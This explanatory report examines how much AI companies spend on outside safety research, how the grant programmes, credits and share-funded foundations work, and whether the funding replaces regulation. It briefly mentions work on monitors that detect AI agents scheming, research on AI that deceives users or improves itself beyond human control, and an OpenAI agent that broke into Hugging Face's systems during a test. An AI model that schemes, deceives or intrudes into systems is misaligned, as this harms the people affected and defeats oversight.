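# Corporate funding of AI safety research: its size relative to the companies and whether it replaces regulation

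## What counts as corporate funding of AI safety

Corporate funding of AI safety research is money or free services that companies in the AI industry give to researchers they do not employ to study the dangers of AI systems. The funders are mainly frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. The recipients work in universities, research institutes and start-ups.

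On 25 October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund of about $10 million, part of it from philanthropists, in a joint statement that appeared as OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). In 2026, Anthropic pledged 5% of its own shares to a new fund for the public benefit (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). If Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion, those shares would be worth $100 billion (Olson, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026), ten thousand times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

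The two figures measure different things, though. The 2023 donors raised money for research on how to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic has not reserved its shares for safety research. It said in the same announcement that it keeps such research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. People need to agree on what counts as funding before they can judge whether companies give a lot or a little, or whether the gifts replace regulation.

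### The forms the money takes

In a pooled industry fund, such as the AI Safety Fund, several companies contribute money and a single administrator makes the grants. The AI Safety Fund's donors published a single total, which, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, covered the four companies and four philanthropic donors, including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The companies therefore contributed less than that total.

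A company can also run a grant programme alone. It writes the call for proposals, picks the winners and pays them, which gives it more say over the subject than any other form of funding. Anthropic's $200 million for studying and addressing the effects of AI on workers is an example, although that subject may not count as safety.

Some corporate gifts come as credits, which give free or discounted use of the company's own models or computers. The Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, relies partly on credits. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic agreed to supply computing power, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and the technology news site DIGIT put the cloud computing credits on offer at up to £5 million. Companies usually value credits at list price, but serving one more user costs them less than that,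 and the credits may also be worth less to a research group that needs to pay salaries. Counting £5 million of credits and £5 million of cash as £10 million of funding would therefore be a mistake.

The same British programme also takes money from companies, and is the best example of a corporate contribution to a government-run scheme. OpenAI announced a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. This was about a fifth of the total fund, which then stood at a little over £27 million. OpenAI said its grant did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only allowed more of the already vetted projects to be funded. If that is right, OpenAI has much less control over this research than it would in its own programme.

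Some foundations are tied to one company. Olson reported in October 2026 that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and could appoint the company's board. On paper the foundation controls the company, but its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's share price, so it should be counted separately from donors who have no such stake.

The last form is a pledge of shares, where a company promises part of its own equity instead of cash. The pledge's value depends on the market, and a researcher gets nothing until somebody sells the shares or hands them over.

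### Money that belongs in a different column

Internal safety investment is the staff, computing power and money that a company devotes to safety in its own operations. OpenAI justifies funding outsiders by dividing research between internal teams and independent researchers. It argues that a company's own teams suit research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. Conceptual and exploratory research, in its view, often does not suit them, and there a company "do[es] not retain a comparative advantage". Outside grants and internal teams may therefore produce different things, which affects whether one can replace the other.

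Independent philanthropy comes from donors who do not answer to an AI company. Schmidt Sciences, the research charity of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, makes the case for it in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, arguing that companies have weaker commercial incentives to pay for basic safety science than for better products, especially when the benefits are spread widely or arrive late. Philanthropic and corporate support can overlap, as when OpenAI gave researchers in a Schmidt Sciences safety programme access to its models. The grants in such a programme should count as philanthropy and the model access as corporate credits.

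The Alignment Project's £27 million combines public and private money, so it would be wrong to class all of it as industry funding or as public money. The UK AI Security Institute lists government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia among the project's backers, alongside companies, venture capital and charities.

Political donations and lobbying are separate from safety funding because their purpose is to influence who makes the law or what is in it. Anthropic has promised that none of the shares in its new fund will pay for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad, but the promise doesn't cover the rest of the company's money. Counting political spending as safety funding would also make safety funding appear to influence legislation, without showing whether grants do.

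### Safety, responsibility, resilience

AI safety research aims to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems, including loss of control over them, misuse of them and failures in use. A grant for better red teaming, which means methodically probing a model for harmful abilities or outputs, is a clear example. Alignment research also counts. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes alignment as steering advanced systems to act reliably as people intend, without unintended or harmful behaviour. The Alignment Project pays for work that can seem remote from any danger, such as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography, and it can be unclear whether a given theorem is safety research or just mathematics. The best guide is whether the grant is meant to help the recipient learn about harm from AI or how to prevent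 it.

Companies also use three looser labels, and each of them takes in a good deal more than research.

"Responsible AI" usually refers to a company's standards of conduct in building and selling its products, such as privacy, fairness and documentation. Teaching a sales team the privacy rules is responsible AI but not safety research, because it doesn't investigate anything. A study of whether a hiring model rejects qualified women more often than qualified men is harder to classify. It belongs in the count because it measures a failure in use, though many people who work on loss of control would not consider it part of their field. "Responsible" can also be read much more broadly. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", and on that reading almost everything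 the company buys would qualify.

"Resilience" is a society's capacity to withstand harm from AI that developers have failed to prevent. OpenAI uses the phrase "AI resilience" in its grant announcement without defining it. Paying a water company to secure its control systems against intruders who use AI would clearly be funding for resilience, not safety research. Grants on AI and biology, which the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists from June 2025, are harder to classify. One grant could easily pay both for testing how far a model helps a novice make a pathogen, which is safety research, and for finding a quicker way to make vaccines, which is resilience. Anthropic's $200 million for labour-market effects fits better under resilience than under safety, because a bookkeeper can lose a job to a model that works well and that nobody has misused.

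"AI for good" means using AI for socially useful ends. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic pays the members of its Claude Corps programme and gives at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant each, plus free credits for its Claude models. The grants total at least $4 million and may do a lot of good, but they help people use the product and do not examine its dangers. Anthropic's discounts for scientific institutions are harder to classify, because one laboratory may use a discounted model to study proteins while another uses it to study how models deceive their users. Only the second discount is safety funding, and a company's published total is unlikely to separate the two.

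### Announced, approved, paid

A pledge is money that a donor has announced. A commitment is money that a donor has approved for a named recipient, and a disbursement is money that the recipient has received. Press releases tend to use "commit" for all three, so the word alone doesn't show which one is meant.

The Alignment Project shows how pledges, commitments and payments differ. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million in pledges, according to the UK AI Security Institute. In February 2026 the Institute announced another £12 million and, on the same day, its first 60 grants. For about seven months, the fund had a public total but no grantees. OpenAI's £5.6 million was in one sense a commitment as soon as the company approved it, because the company had named the programme it would fund. To a researcher, it was still a pledge until the Institute awarded a grant. Payment comes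 later, often in instalments, and a project that stops early may never receive the full sum.

Anthropic's contribution of 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, is still a pledge rather than a disbursement because no outside recipient has been named. In October 2026 the contribution still needed stockholder approval. *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news article in 日本時事新聞 on the final prospectus, reports that the company had transferred the shares by 19 November. The new owner is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, and the company has yet to explain in detail how it will use the money. The co-founders' promises to give away 80% of their own shares are even less firm, since the prospectus describes them as voluntary and revocable.

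### Reading a company's accounts

A sum such as $10 million can look large or small depending on what it is compared with. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, which Tully examines in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), illustrate this.

Revenue is what a company earns from its customers in a given period. Anthropic's was $16.3 billion in those six months. Research and development expense is the cost of creating new products and improving old ones. For an AI company, this is mostly researchers' pay and computing power for experiments and training. Companies normally include internal safety research in this figure and don't report it separately.

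Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Tully found that Anthropic had spent only $482 million on them, because it has mostly rented its compute, the computing power used to train, study and run models. Rent is an operating cost, whereas a company that builds its own data centres, as Google does, records much of its compute spending as capital expenditure. Compute can therefore appear in different parts of different companies' accounts. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion. The company has also signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, and it cannot cancel 70% of them by value. In such contracts, a "commitment" is a debt that a court would enforce, so it is much firmer than a "commitment" in an announcement about grants.

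By these figures, a $10 million gift would equal about 2% of Anthropic's capital expenditure for the half-year and about 0.06% of its revenue. The same gift therefore looks more generous when compared with capital expenditure than with revenue.

Valuation is the price investors put on the whole company at one moment, not money the company can spend. Anthropic's was $965 billion in a funding round in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). By late October, the market expected a valuation between $1.8 trillion and $2 trillion, Tully reported. A donated 5% stake would have been worth about $48 billion in the spring and up to $100 billion in the autumn, even though the donor had not given a larger share. Profit is currently an even worse measure. Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the half-year, nearly all of it from a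 change in the paper value of notes that convert into shares, while its adjusted operating income was $1.62 billion.

### Two claims about substitution

The claim about internal work is that a company that pays for outside safety research does less safety work of its own than it otherwise would. The claim about regulation is that these payments make an AI law less likely, weaker or later.

Corporate grants could replace regulation without replacing a company's own safety work, or the reverse. People often conflate the two claims because both treat a grant as a cheap substitute for something better. If a company pays into a pooled fund, keeps all its safety staff, and persuades a legislature that the fund makes a bill unnecessary, the grant has replaced a law but no internal work. If the company instead closes a testing team and sends the savings to universities, while the legislature passes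 the bill it was going to pass anyway, the grant has replaced only internal work.

If OpenAI's $7.5 million grant replaced an equal amount of internal spending, the loss would be hard to notice in a company of that scale. The grant's size doesn't limit its political effect in the same way, because a legislator looking for a reason to delay regulation may find a small grant as useful as a large one.

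The companies have made statements relevant to both claims. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said in the UK government's press release that the company's support "complements our internal alignment work". The Frontier Model Forum called the AI Safety Fund an important part of keeping the voluntary commitment its members made at the White House in 2023 to help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems. Glaese's remark doesn't show what OpenAI would have spent on its own safety teams without the grant. Testing the claim about regulation would require knowing what legislators would have done if the companies had promised nothing.

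## What company grant programmes pay for

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund has paid mostly for tests of whether an AI model can help somebody do serious harm. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI funded it with Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the four companies founded, usually gives the fund's total as "$10 million+", and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives it as $12 million.

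The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in April 2024. Its administrator invited particular researchers instead of holding an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The grants were for new ways to evaluate models, including red teaming and benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. They paid only for research on models that companies had already deployed, so the research could not reveal dangers in a model awaiting release. Twelve recipients shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000 each.

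The second round was open to all. Its calls for proposals closed in January 2025 and covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) and synthetic content, such as AI-generated pictures and sound. The cybersecurity call, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year. It covered tests of whether models can find and exploit new security holes, forecasts of how AI will change the number of attacks, and "uplift studies", which compare people working alone with people helped by an AI system.

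The fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum named them in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* on 11 December 2025, almost eleven months after the deadline, which is nearly as long as the projects are meant to last. The winners share a little over $5.2 million, an average of about $475,000 each. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, is building monitors that watch an AI agent from the outside for signs of scheming, or pursuing hidden aims. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. A group at the University of Toronto is studying whether AI agents that work together start punishing one another for breaking rules, and whether that keeps the group in order.

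The two rounds total about $9.2 million. In the annual report, the Forum's executive director said more than $10 million had been allocated through the fund. The Forum also makes some grants directly, which may explain the difference. If the fund's total is $12 million, less than $3 million remains, before any administrative costs. The Forum took over the fund's management in 2025 and plans to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent bottlenecks.

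### Two benchmarks and a laboratory trial

The fund's most visible product is the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, created it to test whether an AI model could give practical help to someone troubleshooting failed virus experiments. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, SecureBio's team wrote 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, and experts checked them.

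Developers now use SecureBio's questions in their own safety reports. OpenAI tested its models on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, and every model scored above the human average of 40%, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) evaluated a Meta programming model on the Virology Capabilities Test itself and a companion test on human pathogens. It found the model roughly level with human experts and no better than other open models.

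OpenAI had paid into the fund, so it now has better tests from a group the fund supported. Regulators and academic researchers can also use the Virology Capabilities Test. But once every model beats the average person, such a test is less useful as a warning. It can confirm that models have passed a certain level, but it can't show what a novice could do with their help.

Nemesys Insights, a research company, built a similar tool for bacteria. It divided a biological attack into the steps an attacker must complete and wrote about 1,000 prompts to test how much a model helps with them. The Forum and its grantee held back the prompts while they checked whether publishing them would help an attacker. But a first paper on how the benchmark works came out in 2025, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites it.

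Neither benchmark involves hands-on laboratory work. To fill that gap, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit for pandemic prevention, paid for a trial with novices in a real laboratory. One group has help from a leading AI model and the other has only the internet. Both attempt the same multi-step procedure under Biosafety Level 2, the standard for moderate-risk microbes. If the AI group succeeds more often, the model has given real uplift. An independent board reviews the results before anyone can publish them.

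*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which appeared in February 2026, reports a trial that fits this description, though it may not be the same one. The paper describes it as the largest public randomised trial of how AI affects novices' performance in this kind of biology. Earlier hands-on studies were short or were pilots with ten people or fewer. Trials like this are expensive and slow, and no single company gains much commercially from them, so they are a good use of pooled money.

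The Forum described all three projects but did not say what each one cost. The first-round average of $333,000 is the best available guide to the cost of each of the two benchmarks.

### OpenAI's early grants and the Alignment Project

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants offered $10 million in December 2023 for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Universities, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

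Companies rely on people to judge a model's answers during training, but people cannot reliably judge a million lines of code written by a system cleverer than they are. OpenAI's grant programme addressed this weakness. It sought research on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, whether researchers can understand what happens inside a model, and whether AI systems can help people check the work of other AI systems.

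Eric Schmidt was OpenAI's partner in the programme. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture. A single comment is weak evidence, but if it is right, OpenAI contributed $5 million or less.

OpenAI's next large grant was £5.6 million ($7.5 million) to the UK government's Alignment Project. It is the only corporate cash contribution to that fund whose amount has been published. The government announced support from Microsoft on the same day in February 2026 but gave no figure.

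The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and chose 60 projects, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. An even split of the £27 million would give each project £450,000, and OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 projects at that rate.

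The research is much less like product testing than the work the AI Safety Fund supports. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI, including what a system should remember and forget.

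Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the training process. Training can end in many different versions of a model, and developers can't easily predict which one they will get. Their method follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict and perhaps to steer. These three projects are the kind of exploratory work that OpenAI says it pays outsiders to do, and a company couldn't use any of them in next month's safety report.

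The money has not yet led to a regular programme. In February, UK AISI said applications for another round would open in the summer. *UK AISI's The Alignment Project* later said that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute still expected to make other academic grants.

### The calls of 2026

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a funding call worth up to $10 million for research on groups of AI agents. Its partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is also supporting the call. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) notes that most safety tests examine one model at a time. Agents from different companies will soon negotiate and trade with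 one another, and a group can fail in ways that none of its members would alone.

The call covers four subjects. Researchers can build realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces, or study how networks of agents become unstable. They can also test the systems that agents use to prove their identity and keep their commitments, or develop ways to monitor agents after release and limit the harm they do together.

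Grants are either up to $300,000 or from $300,000 to $1 million, and last one or two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Reviewers ask whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem on their own. That is a sensible question for a fund with company backing, because firms that sell agents will pay for some of this research anyway. Schmidt Sciences manages the call, and one or more of the partners fund each winning project. The partners announced the total but not how much each is contributing, so Google might be paying for most of it or very little. They planned to notify the winners in autumn 2026.

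Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI start-up, offers only credits. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (24 August 2026) offers up to $50,000 of credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting models. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company's list of possible subjects includes the problem that users can retrain such a model until its safeguards disappear. The company also suggests training a model in defensive cybersecurity and then measuring how much better it has also become at attacking.

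Credits suit this research better than most because the experiments consist largely of retraining models, so the recipients would have had to buy computing power anyway.

A week earlier, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) had named 14 organisations that would share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in API credits for using OpenAI's models through other software. More than 400 people and organisations had responded to the call. The cash grants average about $71,000 each, for six-month projects.

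Most of these projects are not safety research. OpenAI put nine of them under the heading of a more open economy. For example, the Tax Foundation will study how AI could change where public revenue comes from, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design an insurance scheme that pays out when a whole occupation changes. Only two of the 14 clearly concern harm from AI systems. The Institute for Security and Technology will work out how to recognise AI that is improving itself beyond human control and who should respond. The Nuclear Threat Initiative will examine how countries could legally share information about biological risks from AI. If OpenAI divided the cash evenly, these two projects would together receive about $143,000.

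Research on young people has attracted more money. In September, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million for studies of how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. The money comes from the company, not the OpenAI Foundation. On 12 November, OpenAI announced another $2 million for a research network that will develop ways to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. OpenAI didn't name the research teams or say how they would divide the money.

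Both programmes belong only partly in the count. Either could fund a study of whether a chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier, which measures a failure in use, but either could also fund a study of how the same chatbot helps them learn, which does not.

The table separates cash from credits, and company money from partners' money, as far as the funders' announcements allow.

| Programme | Announced | Cash | Credits | Company money | Partners' money |
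|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | $10 million+ or $12 million | None announced | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; split unpublished | Four philanthropic donors; split unpublished |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million, including some funds for computing | None announced | OpenAI; perhaps half or less | Eric Schmidt; perhaps half or more |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 and February 2026 | Most of the £27 million | Cloud and API credits | £5.6 million from OpenAI; no published sums for Microsoft or Anthropic | Governments, charities and investors |
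| Multi-agent call | June 2026 | Up to $10 million | None announced | Google DeepMind and Google.org; split unpublished | Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation |
| OpenAI policy grants | August 2026 | $1 million | Up to $1 million | All | None |
| Thinking Machines grants | August 2026 | None | Up to $50,000 a grant | All | None |
| OpenAI teen research | September 2026 | $5 million | None announced | All | None |
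| OpenAI child research | November 2026 | $2 million | None announced | All of this sum | None in this sum |

Only $15.5 million of the cash can be attributed with certainty to a company rather than its partners, and all of it came from OpenAI. Nearly half of that went to the Alignment Project. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also contributed cash, but the pooled totals don't show how much each gave.

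### A billion dollars of cyberdefence

The table omits OpenAI's largest programme by far, a $1 billion commitment made on 3 September 2026 to help organisations with small security budgets defend themselves against hackers. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks, non-profits and the maintainers of open-source software. They get subsidised access to Daybreak, OpenAI's range of AI models and products for cyberdefence, and OpenAI wants them to use the full $1 billion within six months.

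OpenAI was under scrutiny over AI safety when it committed US$1 billion to cyberdefence. In a July test, one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026).

Very little of the $1 billion appears to be for research. A water utility can use Daybreak to find and repair weaknesses in its old code. That may prevent a great deal of harm, including from attackers who use AI, and could easily do more good than another benchmark. But the programme counts as resilience rather than research, because the utility is protecting its own equipment and has no reason to investigate how AI systems become dangerous.

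The part closest to research is a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps American public bodies with cyber threats. The pilot will train a first group of defenders and try to develop a method that others can copy. OpenAI did not state a separate budget for it.

Most of the money probably goes to product access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit toward OpenAI's own products. OpenAI is inconsistent, saying in one place that the money covers access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another that it is all "subsidized Daybreak access".

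OpenAI hasn't published what the programme will cost it, but its prices give some indication. It sells Daybreak Blue, the version for common defensive work, to verified government bodies at half the standard commercial price. If it at least breaks even on those sales, $1 billion of credits, valued at the standard price, would cost it no more than $500 million to provide. If running the models cost a fifth of the standard price, the credits would cost it $200 million. These figures are only illustrations, since OpenAI may be selling to governments at a loss.

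The cost also depends on who accepts the offer. OpenAI spends some computing power and a few hours of support on a small water company that would never have bought Daybreak, but it loses a sale if the credits go to a regional bank that was about to pay full price. Some users will probably become paying customers when the subsidy ends, so the programme will have worked like a free trial for them. The $1 billion may never be used in full. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says applicants are not guaranteed funding or access, and unused credits cost the company almost nothing.

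At its face value of $1 billion, this programme is more than ten times as large as all the published sums in the table combined, even with the partners' money included. Anyone who quotes a total for the industry should therefore say whether it includes this programme.

### Favoured subjects and missing recipients

The AI Safety Fund focuses most on biological and computer attacks. Judging by their titles, at least five of its 11 second-round projects are about one or the other. This fits the Frontier Model Forum's stated main concern, which is severe threats to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Developers also need tests for these dangers before they release a model. AI agents are the other popular topic, funded through the multi-agent call and several of the fund's own grants. OpenAI has also recently begun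 funding research on young people, and within about two months promised almost as much for it as it gave to the Alignment Project.

These programmes fund little research on some kinds of harm. Discrimination by AI systems used in hiring or lending affects people now, but none of the programmes makes it a main subject. The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals on synthetic content, but none of the 11 winning titles mentions it. Research on whether companies keep their safety promises is also scarce, although it would need independent funding more than most subjects.

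The length of the grants also limits what researchers can study. OpenAI's policy projects last six months, the fund's cybersecurity projects at most a year, and the multi-agent projects up to two years. Researchers can build a benchmark in that time, but they cannot follow a group of teenagers into adulthood to study how AI affects them.

Companies announced much of the money without naming recipients. The programmes in the table, excluding the 2023 Fast Grants, total about $37.5 million in cash. This total uses the higher figure for the AI Safety Fund and counts only OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project. About $17.7 million has gone to selected projects: $9.2 million from the AI Safety Fund, $7.5 million from OpenAI through the Alignment Project and $1 million in policy grants. Another $17 million is for the multi-agent call and the two programmes on young people, whose funders announced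 the sums before naming any research teams. The remaining $2.8 million or so was left in the AI Safety Fund after two rounds.

Even a published list of winners may not show how much each one received. The Forum and OpenAI named the groups that won the fund's second round and the policy grants, but gave only a total for each set. For example, the Forum's announcement doesn't give Morgan State University's share of the $5.2 million, though the terms of the cybersecurity call suggest that it was between $350,000 and $600,000.

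## Foundations and shares set aside by AI companies

In autumn 2026, the shares that OpenAI and Anthropic had set aside for public purposes were worth about $200 billion on paper, more than 5,000 times the $37.5 million in cash from the grant programmes above. Hardly any of the value of these shares had reached a recipient, and neither company's fund appears to have published a total for safety research.

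### How a share becomes a grant

A foundation that holds shares in a company has to get cash from them before it can pay a grant, because a research group can't pay salaries with shares. It can sell some of the shares or collect dividends, which are payments a company makes to its shareholders.

A 1% dividend on a $130 billion stake would bring a foundation $1.3 billion a year without it having to sell any shares. But companies that need their cash for computing power rarely pay dividends, so a foundation that holds AI shares will mostly have to sell them to raise money.

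Large shareholdings take time to sell. While a company is private, a shareholder has to find a buyer and often needs the company's consent. A stock-market listing makes sales easier, but a very large holder still can't sell everything at once. In Anthropic's initial public offering, which closed in November, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion of stock (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). To sell its $70 billion stake all at once, Anthropic's public benefit fund would have to find buyers for about three-quarters as much stock as the entire offering, and the attempt would push the price down.

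The share price also changes every day. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, 7% above the offer price. On paper, the 5% stake had gained about $5 billion, some 500 times the size of the AI Safety Fund, but there was no more cash to give away than before.

A foundation meant to last will spend only a small part of its wealth each year. At 5%, a $70 billion stake would support about $3.5 billion in annual grants.

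### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a company under it. It finished restructuring the two in October 2025. The chair of OpenAI's board, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. The foundation held a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and would get more shares if the company reached a certain valuation.

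At the same time, OpenAI announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to technical work on "AI resilience". It compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet to protect power grids, hospitals and banks. OpenAI set no deadline for spending the money, which would last 25 years at $1 billion a year.

The OpenAI Foundation now has three programmes: Life Sciences and Curing Diseases, AI Resilience, and Civil Society and Philanthropy. Its website describes AI Resilience as support for "practical technical solutions for maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks". That description would cover safety research, such as studies of how models deceive their users, but also work that is not safety research, such as a tool that helps a hospital get more out of AI. The website lists no amount for any of the three programmes.

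The OpenAI Foundation's community grants are the best documented. The foundation launched its first People-First AI Fund, worth $50 million, in 2025. That December it awarded $40.5 million to 208 American non-profits for purposes such as technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

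A second fund of $50 million followed in October 2026. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the 163 organisations that received grants. One recipient, a legal aid office in Bakersfield, is testing AI tools for taking on new clients. Another, the Nashville Jazz Workshop, wants to make its concert archive searchable. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI products or none, so the programme is much less self-serving than a gift of OpenAI credits would be. But it supports the use of AI rather than research into its risks.

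The OpenAI Foundation appears to have given almost nothing to safety research in 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its total grants for the year at about $41 million. That figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with the $40.5 million that Bloomberg reported for community groups. If it is right, no more than about $1 million was left for health and AI resilience together.

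The sums became much larger in 2026. An advisory board that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta had urged OpenAI to give its non-profit significantly more resources, Fortune (2026) reported. In March the foundation pledged to make $1 billion in grants over the following year, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. It approved the full amount within eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars by early December, according to *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a brief report on the Chinese business news site TMTPost.

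The share of that $1 billion that went to AI resilience is probably the largest unknown in any estimate of corporate safety funding. A tenth would be $100 million, more than twice the cash in all the grant programmes above combined, and a third would make the foundation one of the largest funders of such work anywhere. Outsiders cannot tell how much went to AI resilience without a breakdown by programme, or how much of that was for safety research without a list of projects.

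### The payout rate and the 5% rule

A foundation's payout rate is its yearly grants divided by the value of its assets. The OpenAI Foundation's rate depends on whether its assets are valued at $130 billion, the figure from the restructuring, or $167 billion, the figure reported for the end of 2025. EconoTimes splits the larger figure into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. The rights are even harder to turn into cash than the equity, because the foundation has to receive the shares before it can sell them.

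| Grants | Assets | Payout rate |
|---|---|---|
| $40.5 million announced in December 2025 | $130 billion | 0.03% |
| About $41 million reported for all of 2025 | $167 billion | 0.02% |
| $1 billion pledged in March 2026 for the following year | $130 billion | 0.8% |
| The same $1 billion | $167 billion | 0.6% |

The last two rows show what the foundation pledged, and the rate for money it has actually paid would be lower. The foundation took its present form only in late October 2025, so the 2026 rate is a fairer guide than the 2025 rate. It is still below 1%.

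American tax law requires a private foundation, which typically gets its money from one family or company, to spend about 5% of the value of its investments each year on grants and other charitable costs. A foundation that falls short owes a penalty tax. With $130 billion, the foundation would have to spend $6.5 billion a year under this rule, which would use up its $25 billion commitment in less than four years.

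The minimum payout rule for private foundations doesn't seem to apply to OpenAI's non-profit. It filed its tax return for 2024 on Form 990, the form for public charities, while private foundations use Form 990-PF. The word "foundation" in its new name doesn't change its tax status. Mentat's *A $130B nonprofit that gave away $7.5M*, an unsigned news digest, also says the non-profit has no minimum payout. The digest would be weak evidence alone, but the tax form supports it.

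The 2024 return doesn't establish the charity's status for later years, though. Public charities generally have to show that they draw support from a broad range of sources, and this one reported only $4,433 in contributions for 2024, down from about $5 million the year before. Its status could become harder to defend if contributions stayed that low.

A foundation can reasonably choose to pay out slowly. If it expects its shares to rise by half every year, it can give away far more by waiting. A charity that quintupled its grants in one year and then multiplied them again may also struggle to find enough good projects. Mentat puts the 2024 total at $7.5 million. The new foundation also has to hire people who can judge proposals well.

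For safety research, however, a late grant may be much less useful than an early one. A method for detecting deception in AI models is most useful before companies deploy models that can deceive people effectively. Anyone who expects such models to be deployed within a few years should want the foundation to sell shares and spend more now, even if that leaves a smaller endowment in 2040. Medical research and community grants don't have the same deadline, so a single payout rate for all three programmes would make little sense.

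### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced in October 2026, a month before its shares began trading, that it would give at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, described the pledge as one of the AI companies' responses to growing public hostility.

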